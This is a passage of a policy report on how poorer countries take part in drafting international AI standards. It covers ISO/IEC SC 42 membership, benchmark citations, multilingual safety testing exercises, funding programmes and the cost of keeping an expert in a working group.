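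SC 42 offers such countries an indirect way to influence European standards, because ISO and CEN can develop standards together under an existing agreement. In 2025, SC 42 reported that it was cooperating with the European committee on many projects. The two committees planned joint ballots on a series about functional safety, which covers AI in equipment whose failure could injure someone. A P-member from Africa could vote on those texts. But the EU does not automatically adopt ISO standards. The United States Studies Centre cites ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of how complicated it is to fit an international AI standard to the Act.

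Europe also has better access to SC 42 than most of the world has to JTC 21. ISO lists 29 outside organisations as SC 42 liaisons, which can follow the work and contribute but not vote. At least ten are European, including the Commission and the European Parliament. None is a regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America, though UNESCO and the UN's industrial development agency could raise some of those regions' concerns.

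Poorer governments can enter the ITU more easily, and its African regional groups already submit papers that touch on AI. But standards are only part of the ITU's AI work. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups its AI activities under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. A country can therefore take part in many of them without proposing a test.

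NIST's main framework for AI risk is voluntary and mostly about process, but one of its centres also tests companies' models. In November 2024, eight rich countries, the European Commission and Kenya founded an international network of government AI institutes, which has since run joint tests in several languages. An institute usually needs a company's cooperation to test a model before its release, and a small country has little to offer in return.

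Companies may soon organise their own standards work more formally. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body for AI safety. Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that large companies already set de facto standards that other countries have to work with. A joint body could make those standards more consistent and easier to inspect, but it could also settle them before any national standards body had commented.

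### How MLCommons' benchmarks reached an ISO standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, built the MLPerf benchmarks of computing performance and later a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its working groups develop these benchmarks outside ISO.

SC 42's work on the relevant standard began separately in April 2022, when the committee agreed to vote on a new project on verification and validation (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). These are checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. A joint group with ISO and IEC's software engineering committee worked on the text, and both of the group's convenors represent the British standards body.

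MLCommons also became a liaison organisation of SC 42 and sent technical contributors. More than three years after the ballot decision, the project reached the publication stage as ISO/IEC 42119-3, as did a companion on testing techniques, 42119-2. MLCommons reports that both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

The ISO standard cites the MLCommons benchmark as an example, so nobody is obliged to use it. But a buyer who wants a recognised test, or an auditor judging whether a company's testing was adequate, may choose it because ISO cited it. This gives MLCommons an advantage over developers whose benchmarks nobody on the committee knows.

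By the time a national delegate reads such a draft, the benchmark's developers have already chosen which dangers to test, which prompts and languages to use, how to grade answers and how to combine the scores. For example, a dataset might have 9,000 prompts in English and 1,000 in Swahili. These choices can decide whether a system passes.

| Language | Prompts | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
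| English | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 95 | 0.95% |

The system passes the 1 per cent threshold even though its failure rate in Swahili is ten times its rate in English. A Tanzanian delegate could ask for the threshold to apply to each language separately, and the system would then fail. But the delegate would need to know how the benchmark combines its scores and have the results for each language. If the dataset had no Swahili prompts, there would be no Swahili results to cite.

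The committee could respond to an objection by dropping the reference or adding a warning, but it could not rewrite the prompts, because they belong to a project outside ISO. The developers can also revise their benchmark without a vote by SC 42's members.

MLCommons presents its openness as an answer to this concern. Its working group on AI risk accepts contributors with no role in ISO, and it argues that open benchmarks let a start-up or university test systems without paying licence fees. Contributing could be a cheaper way for a poorer country to shape decisions than sending someone to plenaries. A university that contributed 1,000 good Swahili prompts might change more test results than a delegate who attended every meeting. The university would still have to pay people to write and check the prompts, and a consortium has no duty to give each country an equal say.

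MLCommons is now contributing to two more SC 42 projects. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers what makes a good benchmark and how to assess generative AI, including through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. ISO/IEC 42003 will give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, and MLCommons wants it to show how benchmarks fit into each stage of an AI system's life. A company that is required to have a process could then end up running a particular test because the guidance recommends it.

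### How Singapore prepared its proposal

Singapore proposed 42119-8 and hosted the April 2026 SC 42 plenary that discussed it. According to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*, the proposal builds on the country's existing AI Verify testing toolkit, its starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and its programme for trying out tests on real systems. Singapore's officials therefore brought methods and practical experience to the committee.

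Singapore may also have changed the committee's timetable. In September 2025, SC 42 planned to use number 8 in the testing series for systems that keep learning after release, and that work was at least five years away. Within months, the committee had given the number to the proposal on generative AI. This is weak evidence that Singapore displaced other work, since the committee may only have reassigned a number, but it does suggest that a member with a nearly finished method can move quickly.

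Bhutan, with its cardamom proposal at Codex, and Singapore both offered to write about a subject they knew well. But Singapore is rich, and before asking for a standard it had spent years building its test tools, which a travel grant could not have paid for.

Other members can still change 42119-8. MLex reports that officials at the plenary called for more participation by emerging economies so that the standards would reflect a wider range of uses. Some of those countries received training around the time of the meeting. Whether the training gives them influence depends on how much of the method can still be changed when they comment.

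### Who takes part in SC 42

SC 42 has grown quickly. ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 observers in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 P-members and 26 observers, an increase of 60 per cent overall. The committee also reported more than 800 individual experts.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 says that a third of its member countries are developing nations. Across ISO as a whole, the share is three-quarters. The committee does not break its figure down by income, which matters because "developing" can cover both China and Rwanda. An older public list, from before the committee most recently grew, has 41 participating members (P-members). The table sorts them by the World Bank's 2025 income groups.

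| Income group | P-members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Slovakia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Upper-middle | 6 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Turkey |
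| Lower-middle | 4 | Egypt, India, the Philippines, Zimbabwe |
| Low | 3 | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Uganda |

Poorer countries made up 32 per cent of this list, close to the committee's own figure for developing countries, but low-income countries made up only 7 per cent. The same breakdown is not possible for observers because the list gives their total without naming them.

Leadership is more concentrated. The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and the chair is also American, with a term that lasts until the end of 2027. The committee's 2025 plan lists 19 officer posts, counting the chair, the committee manager, and the convenors and secretaries of its working groups and joint groups.

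| Country | Posts |
|---|---|
| United States | 4 |
| Ireland | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

China and South Africa are the only middle-income countries here, and there are no low-income ones. South Africa's convenor represents ISO's language committee in a joint group, so the Chinese convenor, who leads the group on computational approaches, is the only one from a poorer country that SC 42 itself has chosen. Convenors from Ireland lead the groups on foundational standards and on trustworthiness, where much of the general safety work belongs.

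A small country can win posts in this committee, as Ireland has, though Ireland is wealthy and has a large technology industry. European countries together hold nine of the 19 posts. This fits a wider pattern in ISO and IEC, where the United States Studies Centre found European countries overrepresented relative to how much they innovate.

Project editors, who maintain the drafts, have more direct control over wording than most officers. When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, four appointments went to Britain, two each to France and Germany, and one each to China, India and Japan. That public list is six years old, and the committee had 61 active projects by September 2025, so its current editors may come from a wider range of countries.

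No list of the delegations or resolutions from the Singapore plenary of 20–24 April seems to be public. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), an official release from the opening day, gives only the expected attendance of more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. If only slightly more than 35 bodies came, fewer than half of SC 42's members were present. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* also reports more than 250 participants, but at a separate event that week for officials and industry.

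Attendance at the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which covers all of information technology, gives a rough idea of who might come. At its May 2025 plenary, also in Singapore, the committee recorded 29 P-members and six observers. Ten of the 29 were middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, but none was low-income. Rwanda and Ethiopia attended as observers.

Published decisions show little about each country's role in making them. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) covers 34 resolutions from a meeting in France, which members passed unanimously except where noted.

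### China and India are different from most poorer countries

China has resources that few other developing countries can match. According to the United States Studies Centre, it is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC as a whole. In November 2026, a Chinese news report, 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026), said China was leading the development of 78 international AI standards, in areas such as data governance and human–machine interaction. SC 42 had 61 projects under way a year earlier, so the total probably includes finished standards or work in other bodies. Because the figure counts projects, we can't tell from it how many contain a measurable requirement.

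India hosted the SC 42 plenary in Delhi before the committee met in Sydney and then Singapore. Indian experts have also worked on test standards. A 2024 list from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the country's national standards body, includes an independent expert who contributed to the working draft on verification and validation. That draft has the same title as 42119-3, one of the standards that now cite MLCommons. A Bureau official helped develop a proposal for new work in the same group.

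The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* also shows that far more experts can register than contribute. Four of India's five experts in the group on computational approaches had yet to choose a project. They included employees of the Indian arms of two American companies, Intel and Lytx. Two people from an Indian non-profit had offered to work on impact assessment and then stopped responding. India has many specialists who could replace them, but the same loss could end the participation of a country with only two AI specialists in government.

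Cai and Guan (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report for a forum at China's World AI Conference. They place India and Brazil among the countries that pursue their own technology and rules, and Pacific island and Caribbean states among those that rely on regional and multilateral bodies. They argue that real inclusion depends less on seats than on whether a country can evaluate models, build datasets and get access to computing power. By their count, Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 per cent of the American total. A country without its own data centre can rent computing power abroad to run a benchmark, but it still needs money and people who can interpret the results.

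The official share of developing countries on SC 42 is a poor measure of who drafts its standards. It could stay at a third for years while the poorest members did almost none of the drafting.

### A company's threshold and a government's test

OpenAI's safety framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber risk, which calls for safeguards even during a model's development. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI and other developers, partly by having them attack simulated company networks. The results can help show how close a model is to such a level.

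The company writes the threshold, and a British government body builds the test. No international committee votes on either. If nobody defends the simulated network in the test, a successful attack is good evidence of what a model can do, but it does not directly predict how often the model would break into a well-defended company.

A poorer country might instead base the threshold on attacks against weakly defended networks, which may better reflect its risk because many of its hospitals and ministries cannot afford full-time security staff. If a new model could break into such a network but not a well-defended one, a threshold based on the well-defended network would not be met, even though the hospitals were already in danger.

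Companies and institutes can respond to a new model within weeks, while an ISO project can take three years, which is a good reason not to put every cyber threshold to a vote of national standards bodies. A company can quickly lower its own threshold when new evidence appears, but it can also raise it when the old one becomes inconvenient. Independent tests make such changes easier to notice, but outside governments still have no vote on them.

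### Would an ISO standard still matter?

WTO members must normally base their product rules on formal standards, which gives those standards a force in trade law that a company's framework lacks. The WTO is a liaison organisation of SC 42 and provided a keynote speaker for its April 2023 plenary.

Suppose a country wants to regulate devices that use AI to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays. If an ISO test method exists, exporters can ask why the country has not used it. The government could reply that the method relies on images from patients unlike its own, but it would need evidence. It would have been better off getting suitable images, or a requirement for local testing, into the standard before it was published.

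The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, so it clearly applies to a medical device or toy that contains AI. An online chatbot is more likely to count as a service, and WTO rules on technical standards are weaker for services. Trade law therefore gives countries a stronger reason to take part in standards for AI-enabled products than to expect SC 42 to control the most powerful general models.

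Buyers could further extend the reach of formal standards by requiring suppliers to meet them. A ministry can write a standard into its contracts even though government purchasing mostly falls outside the agreement on technical barriers, and a bank could do the same without any law requiring it. ISO 9000 spread through European business in much this way. ISO/IEC 42001 could too, now that SC 42 has published rules for the bodies that certify companies against it. Singapore already has an accreditation programme for such certification.

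A small supplier in Ghana might then have to pay for a certificate before it could bid, even if its software was safe. The supplier could also benefit, because a certificate that foreign buyers recognise may be worth more to an unknown company than to a famous one. SC 42's members can influence some of the details that determine which effect is larger, such as how much documentation the standard requires and whether the guidance includes a cheap way to comply.

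Governments may eventually also give formal status to thresholds for the most capable models. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister told the United Nations that countries needed common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Such an institution would probably begin with the tests that companies and institutes already use, because few others exist. Poorer countries would be represented when governments approved those tests, but they would need technical results of their own to change them.

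## What is being funded to bring poorer countries into AI standards?

Most of the AI help announced for poorer countries in 2025 and 2026 pays for training, events and advice. Some of it prepares people to comment on standards, but no AI programme seems to pay an expert to draft one. Joint tests by government AI institutes, with Kenya among the members, come closest to helping a poorer country supply data. The offers are fairly well documented, although few have a published budget. It is too early to know whether they have changed any standard.

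### What the standards bodies offer

ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at an AI standards summit in South Korea in December 2025. According to the ITU, they promised to build a more inclusive community for developing and applying standards, and to "enhance public-private collaboration on AI capacity building". The commitments include no sum, deadline or number of people. Companies could bring money and engineers to this work, but that would carry the same risk of dependence as in the ITU's study groups.

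In *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), ISO said it expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. The ITU later reported about 270 from 49.

A Japanese-funded ITU project offers more specific help. In 2025 it ran workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia for 253 people from 16 countries, according to the ITU. That averages about 16 people per country, enough to form a small national committee if they stay in touch and their employers give them time. The project also assessed what further training these countries need.

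Other ITU programmes are larger but less directly related to standards. The ITU's AI Skills Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries, according to IT-Online. The coalition also plans AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries. The clubs may eventually produce engineers, but not in time to work on the standards now being drafted.

In May 2026, the ITU's *Allocations of Savings Achieved in 2025 Budget Implementation* (2026) proposed spending 1 million Swiss francs on 18 consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good, the ITU's programme of AI events and projects. Their work would include giving developing countries technical guidance on developing and implementing AI standards. But the activities listed under that task are machine-learning competitions, the Skills Coalition and start-up contests, which don't normally lead to comments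 on draft standards. The Council probably approved the money in some form, since the ITU lists a Council resolution on the savings from later that month. The money came from a one-off surplus and covers only 2026 and 2027, while an ISO project can take three years.

In July 2025 the standards bodies also launched a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and reports, with training to follow in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). A small ministry can use it to look up what is in force or under development instead of spending days searching, but the ministry still needs someone to read the drafts.

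The ITU's general fellowships can pay part of a delegate's trip to AI discussions, some of which concern measurement. Study Group 13 is working on a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecoms, and its African regional group already submits papers on AI. The study group may be the easiest place for an African regulator to propose a test, although the test would cover AI in telecoms rather than AI safety in general.

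Some emerging economies received training around SC 42's Singapore plenary in April 2026. Singapore also works with ANSI, the American standards body, to support countries in South-East Asia. It is unclear how many people that work reaches or whether any of them will draft standards text.

### Summits, a scientific panel and a proposed fund

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, according to *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief by Narayanan and Danish for the South Centre, a research organisation run by developing-country governments. The brief also reports that leading AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, and to report their progress through an existing international framework.

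Better company tests could protect Swahili or Bengali speakers sooner than a formal standard would, but the companies would still choose the questions and grade their own products. A second outcome, the Trusted AI Commons, is meant to bring together technical tools and benchmarks. If these are free and cover a poorer country's languages, they could make it cheaper for that country to run its own tests.

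One of two new bodies set up by the UN is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada chair it. The panel reviews existing research and does not run tests, so it can report that few safety studies cover African languages but cannot carry out those studies itself.

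The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments and others discuss cooperation there, but it does not write standards. That meeting was part of a week of events that drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

The largest sum is a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which the UN Secretary-General called for in New Delhi. It would pay for skills, data, computing power and models in developing countries. Countries need these resources to test AI systems, so the fund could help with data in a way that travel grants cannot. But donations would be voluntary, and the target is about 75 times what FAO and WHO planned to spend over 12 years on the second Codex fund, which ran short of money. It is unclear whether any government has pledged to contribute.

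### What each offer pays for

| Offer | Published size | Place on the ladder of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ITU's general fellowships | At least 178 a year, for all subjects | Attending, with preference for people who contribute |
| Japanese-funded ITU workshops | 253 people from 16 countries | Preparation for commenting |
| AI Skills Coalition | Target of 10,000 people in 2025 | None directly |
| AI for Good staff | 1 million Swiss francs for 18 people | Guidance that might help with commenting |
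| Seoul Statement | No sum | None yet |
| Companies' New Delhi commitments | No sum | Data, but companies supply it |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | More than 6,000 translated prompts | Supplying data, but not to a standards committee |
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion sought | Could pay for supplying data |

None of these offers pays for an expert's time in an AI working group over several years, or for a convenor or project editor from a poorer country. ISO's twinning could in principle support a shared post in SC 42, but nobody seems to have announced one. There is also no dedicated money for turning a country's test results into proposed wording that a committee could adopt.

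This last gap might be cheap to close, because a country that has already tested a system may need only a few weeks of an experienced drafter's time. Someone who has spent years on a committee will know which clause to amend and when the comment period closes, unlike most people attending a general course on AI.

### The ITU's AI decisions in Doha

The ITU's main text on AI is Resolution 214, from 2022. Before the November 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference, members submitted six proposals to amend it. In the CircleID opinion piece *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Anthony Rutkowski describes five as modest, including those from African states and Arab states and a joint one from China, India and Vietnam. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation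 and ethics.

Such a ban could have ended some of the training that poorer countries now receive. In October 2025, for example, the ITU launched an AI governance course in Geneva with participants from 33 countries, and it has since run the course in Africa, the Americas and Asia.

The conference priorities Gibson reports still refer to AI standards, which suggests that the American wording was not fully adopted. But the adopted text is not public and could contain limits that the announcement omits. The announced priorities also include a promise to help developing countries build skills, but no money for it.

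### Kenya and the multilingual tests

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises. The second tested whether two AI models followed safety rules equally well in different languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes aimed to develop a common method and to compare an AI model's grading of the answers with human reviewers' grading.

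They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The exercise produced about 6,000 newly translated prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. An AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

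Invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, for which developers have less training text. Results in Kiswahili also differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. Some answers began with a warning that the request was harmful but still included part of the instructions. A simple check for a warning would have marked those answers as safe, so a reviewer who reads Kiswahili can catch problems that an English-speaking committee could easily miss.

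Kenya's staff annotated the Kiswahili answers, wrote that part of the analysis and received credit as co-authors. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, wrote the annotation guide, built the scoring tool and led the analysis. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures. There is no record that it had direct access to the models during the exercise or a right to repeat the evaluation.

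The label may be a little harsh. Kenya's staff gained experience they can use again, and because both models are open-weight, Kenya could rerun the tests without anyone's permission if it had the computing power. But the criticism identifies a real limit on influence, because when a country supplies data by grading answers to someone else's questions, the test's designer has already decided what that data can show.

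There is no sign yet that the results have entered a standard. They plausibly could, because Singapore led the exercise and also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard on testing generative AI. Singapore's experts could use what they learned about translation and automated grading when drafting it. Kenya's contribution to the text would then be indirect and hard for outsiders to trace.

Kenya could also propose that 42119-8 require separate scores for each language and human checks on a sample of the automated grades. However, Kenya was not among the P-members on SC 42's public membership list, which may be out of date. Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were, and since Swahili is an official or national language in all three, one of them could make a proposal based on Kenya's findings.

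Kenya also joined the third exercise, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

A country can produce a first result without a government institute. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a much smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that can run on a single graphics card. The researchers machine-translated harmful requests from a public benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. After trying 100 requests in each language, they excluded 25 about copyright because these measured the model's ability rather than its safety. On the remaining 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili (10.7 per cent). Across all five translated languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests.

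The sample is small, so eight failures in 75 could reflect a true rate of about 5 to 20 per cent, and no failures in 75 could reflect a rate of up to about 5 per cent. A second AI model did all the grading, and it may have made more mistakes in Swahili than in English. The result is good enough to justify a comment asking a committee to require tests in several languages. Justifying a specific pass threshold would take more prompts and human graders.

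### What governments and campaigners ask for

Governments of poorer countries mostly ask for technical assistance and skills. In the ITU's development arm, Egypt proposed an AI resolution that provides for both, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Egyptian officials answered objections from other countries and regions and helped secure consensus. Egypt will also chair a study group on digital transformation from 2026 to 2029. If the account is right, Egypt influenced the resolution's text, but the resolution concerns what help the ITU gives and does not set a test for AI systems.

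The South Centre brief calls for closer links between the AI summits, the UN bodies and other initiatives, with fair inclusion of developing countries. Narayanan and Danish argue that the many existing forums have overlapping agendas and competing rules, which have sometimes pushed those countries' priorities aside. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow all of SC 42, the ITU, the UN Dialogue and the summits, so it may have to choose between visible political meetings and little-known technical groups.

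The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on human rights in technology, asked at the Seoul summit for "holistic support" for participation in standards bodies (GNI, 2025). This support would presumably have to cover preparation and staff time as well as travel, but GNI does not specify an amount. GNI also wants human rights built into technical specifications, and it criticises AI standards that leave the level of protection to national law.

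These requests may conflict with the demand for faster standards. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the 2025 panel that the usual standards cycle is "not fit for purpose" for AI and called for quicker work. This would help standards keep up with new models but, like ISO's shorter ballots, would leave small countries less time to respond.

### What three years in a working group would cost

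None of the programmes above has published the cost of keeping one expert active in an AI working group. The estimate below covers three years, about the length of an ISO project. Every price in it is an assumption that a standards body could replace with its own figure.

In the middle case, the expert costs an employer $40,000 a year and spends half their time on the working group. The expert makes two trips a year at $5,000 each and joins other meetings online. Another $5,000 a year pays for consultations with companies, hospitals and ministries at home.

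The country also runs one round of tests a year. Writing and checking 1,000 prompts in a local language costs $5,000, at $5 a prompt. Three models answer every prompt, and two people grade each of the 3,000 answers at $1 per grade, which adds $6,000. Computing costs another $1,000, for a total of $12,000 a round.

| Cost over three years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | $18,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
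| Travel | $12,000 | $30,000 | $72,000 |
| Consultation at home | $6,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Testing | $12,000 | $36,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $141,000 | $507,000 |
| Travel as a share of the total | 25% | 21% | 14% |

The low case assumes a quarter of one person's time, at a full-time cost of $24,000 a year, plus one $4,000 trip a year and a single round of tests. The high case assumes a full-time expert at $80,000 a year, three $8,000 trips a year, and two larger rounds of tests a year at $25,000 each. None of the cases includes ISO membership fees.

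In the middle case, a single travel grant of $5,000 would cover less than 4 per cent of the cost. If a grant covered all six trips, the country would still have to find $111,000. Moving every meeting online would save about a fifth of the total, but the country would still need to pay for a salary and testing.

The same $5,000 can still be decisive where, for example, a university already employs the expert and has test results ready.

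Supporting experts would cost little compared with some of the programmes already announced. Counting a franc as a dollar, the 1 million francs for AI for Good staff would support seven experts in the middle case, and one per cent of the proposed UN fund would support more than 200. Funding would not guarantee that they changed anything, and some would take better-paid jobs before the standard was finished. Splitting the post between two people would reduce that risk and add little cost beyond some extra travel.

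### Drafting abroad or adapting at home

Some countries may benefit more from having their few AI experts work on domestic problems. If a government has two AI specialists, assigning one of them half-time to an ISO standard uses a quarter of its expertise. The work could take three years and produce a text that leaves each organisation to set the important thresholds. The specialist could instead help a health ministry set those thresholds for the AI systems it buys, test the systems on local patients and stop the use of any that fail.

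Adapting a standard also brings results sooner. A ministry could add a Swahili safety test to its contracts within months, without persuading SC 42 to accept it. Enforcement matters too, because even a well-drafted standard protects nobody unless someone checks that suppliers meet it. On this view, the ITU's emphasis on skills and on applying standards makes sense, even if it does little to increase poorer countries' influence over them.

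However, a foreign company may ignore a small market's special requirement or stop selling there. For products such as medical devices, exporters also have grounds under trade law to ask why a country has departed from an international standard. If ten governments each write their own Swahili test, they pay ten times for work that one clause in a shared standard could require from every supplier.

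The choice between adapting standards and helping to draft them depends largely on whether a country can fix the problem after publication. A country can add a missing language to a test at home, but it cannot reduce the paperwork that foreign buyers demand from its software exporters under an ISO certificate, so it has to argue for a cheaper method while the standard is still being drafted. A country that mainly buys AI systems therefore has a stronger case for adapting standards, and one that hopes to export them has a stronger case for drafting.

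Domestic work can also provide evidence for a later proposal. A regulator that has tested hospital systems for a year knows which failures matter and can send its results to a committee as a written comment. If five governments in East and Central Africa shared the tests and one expert, each would pay about $28,000 over three years under the middle estimate, slightly less than the cost of the expert's six trips.
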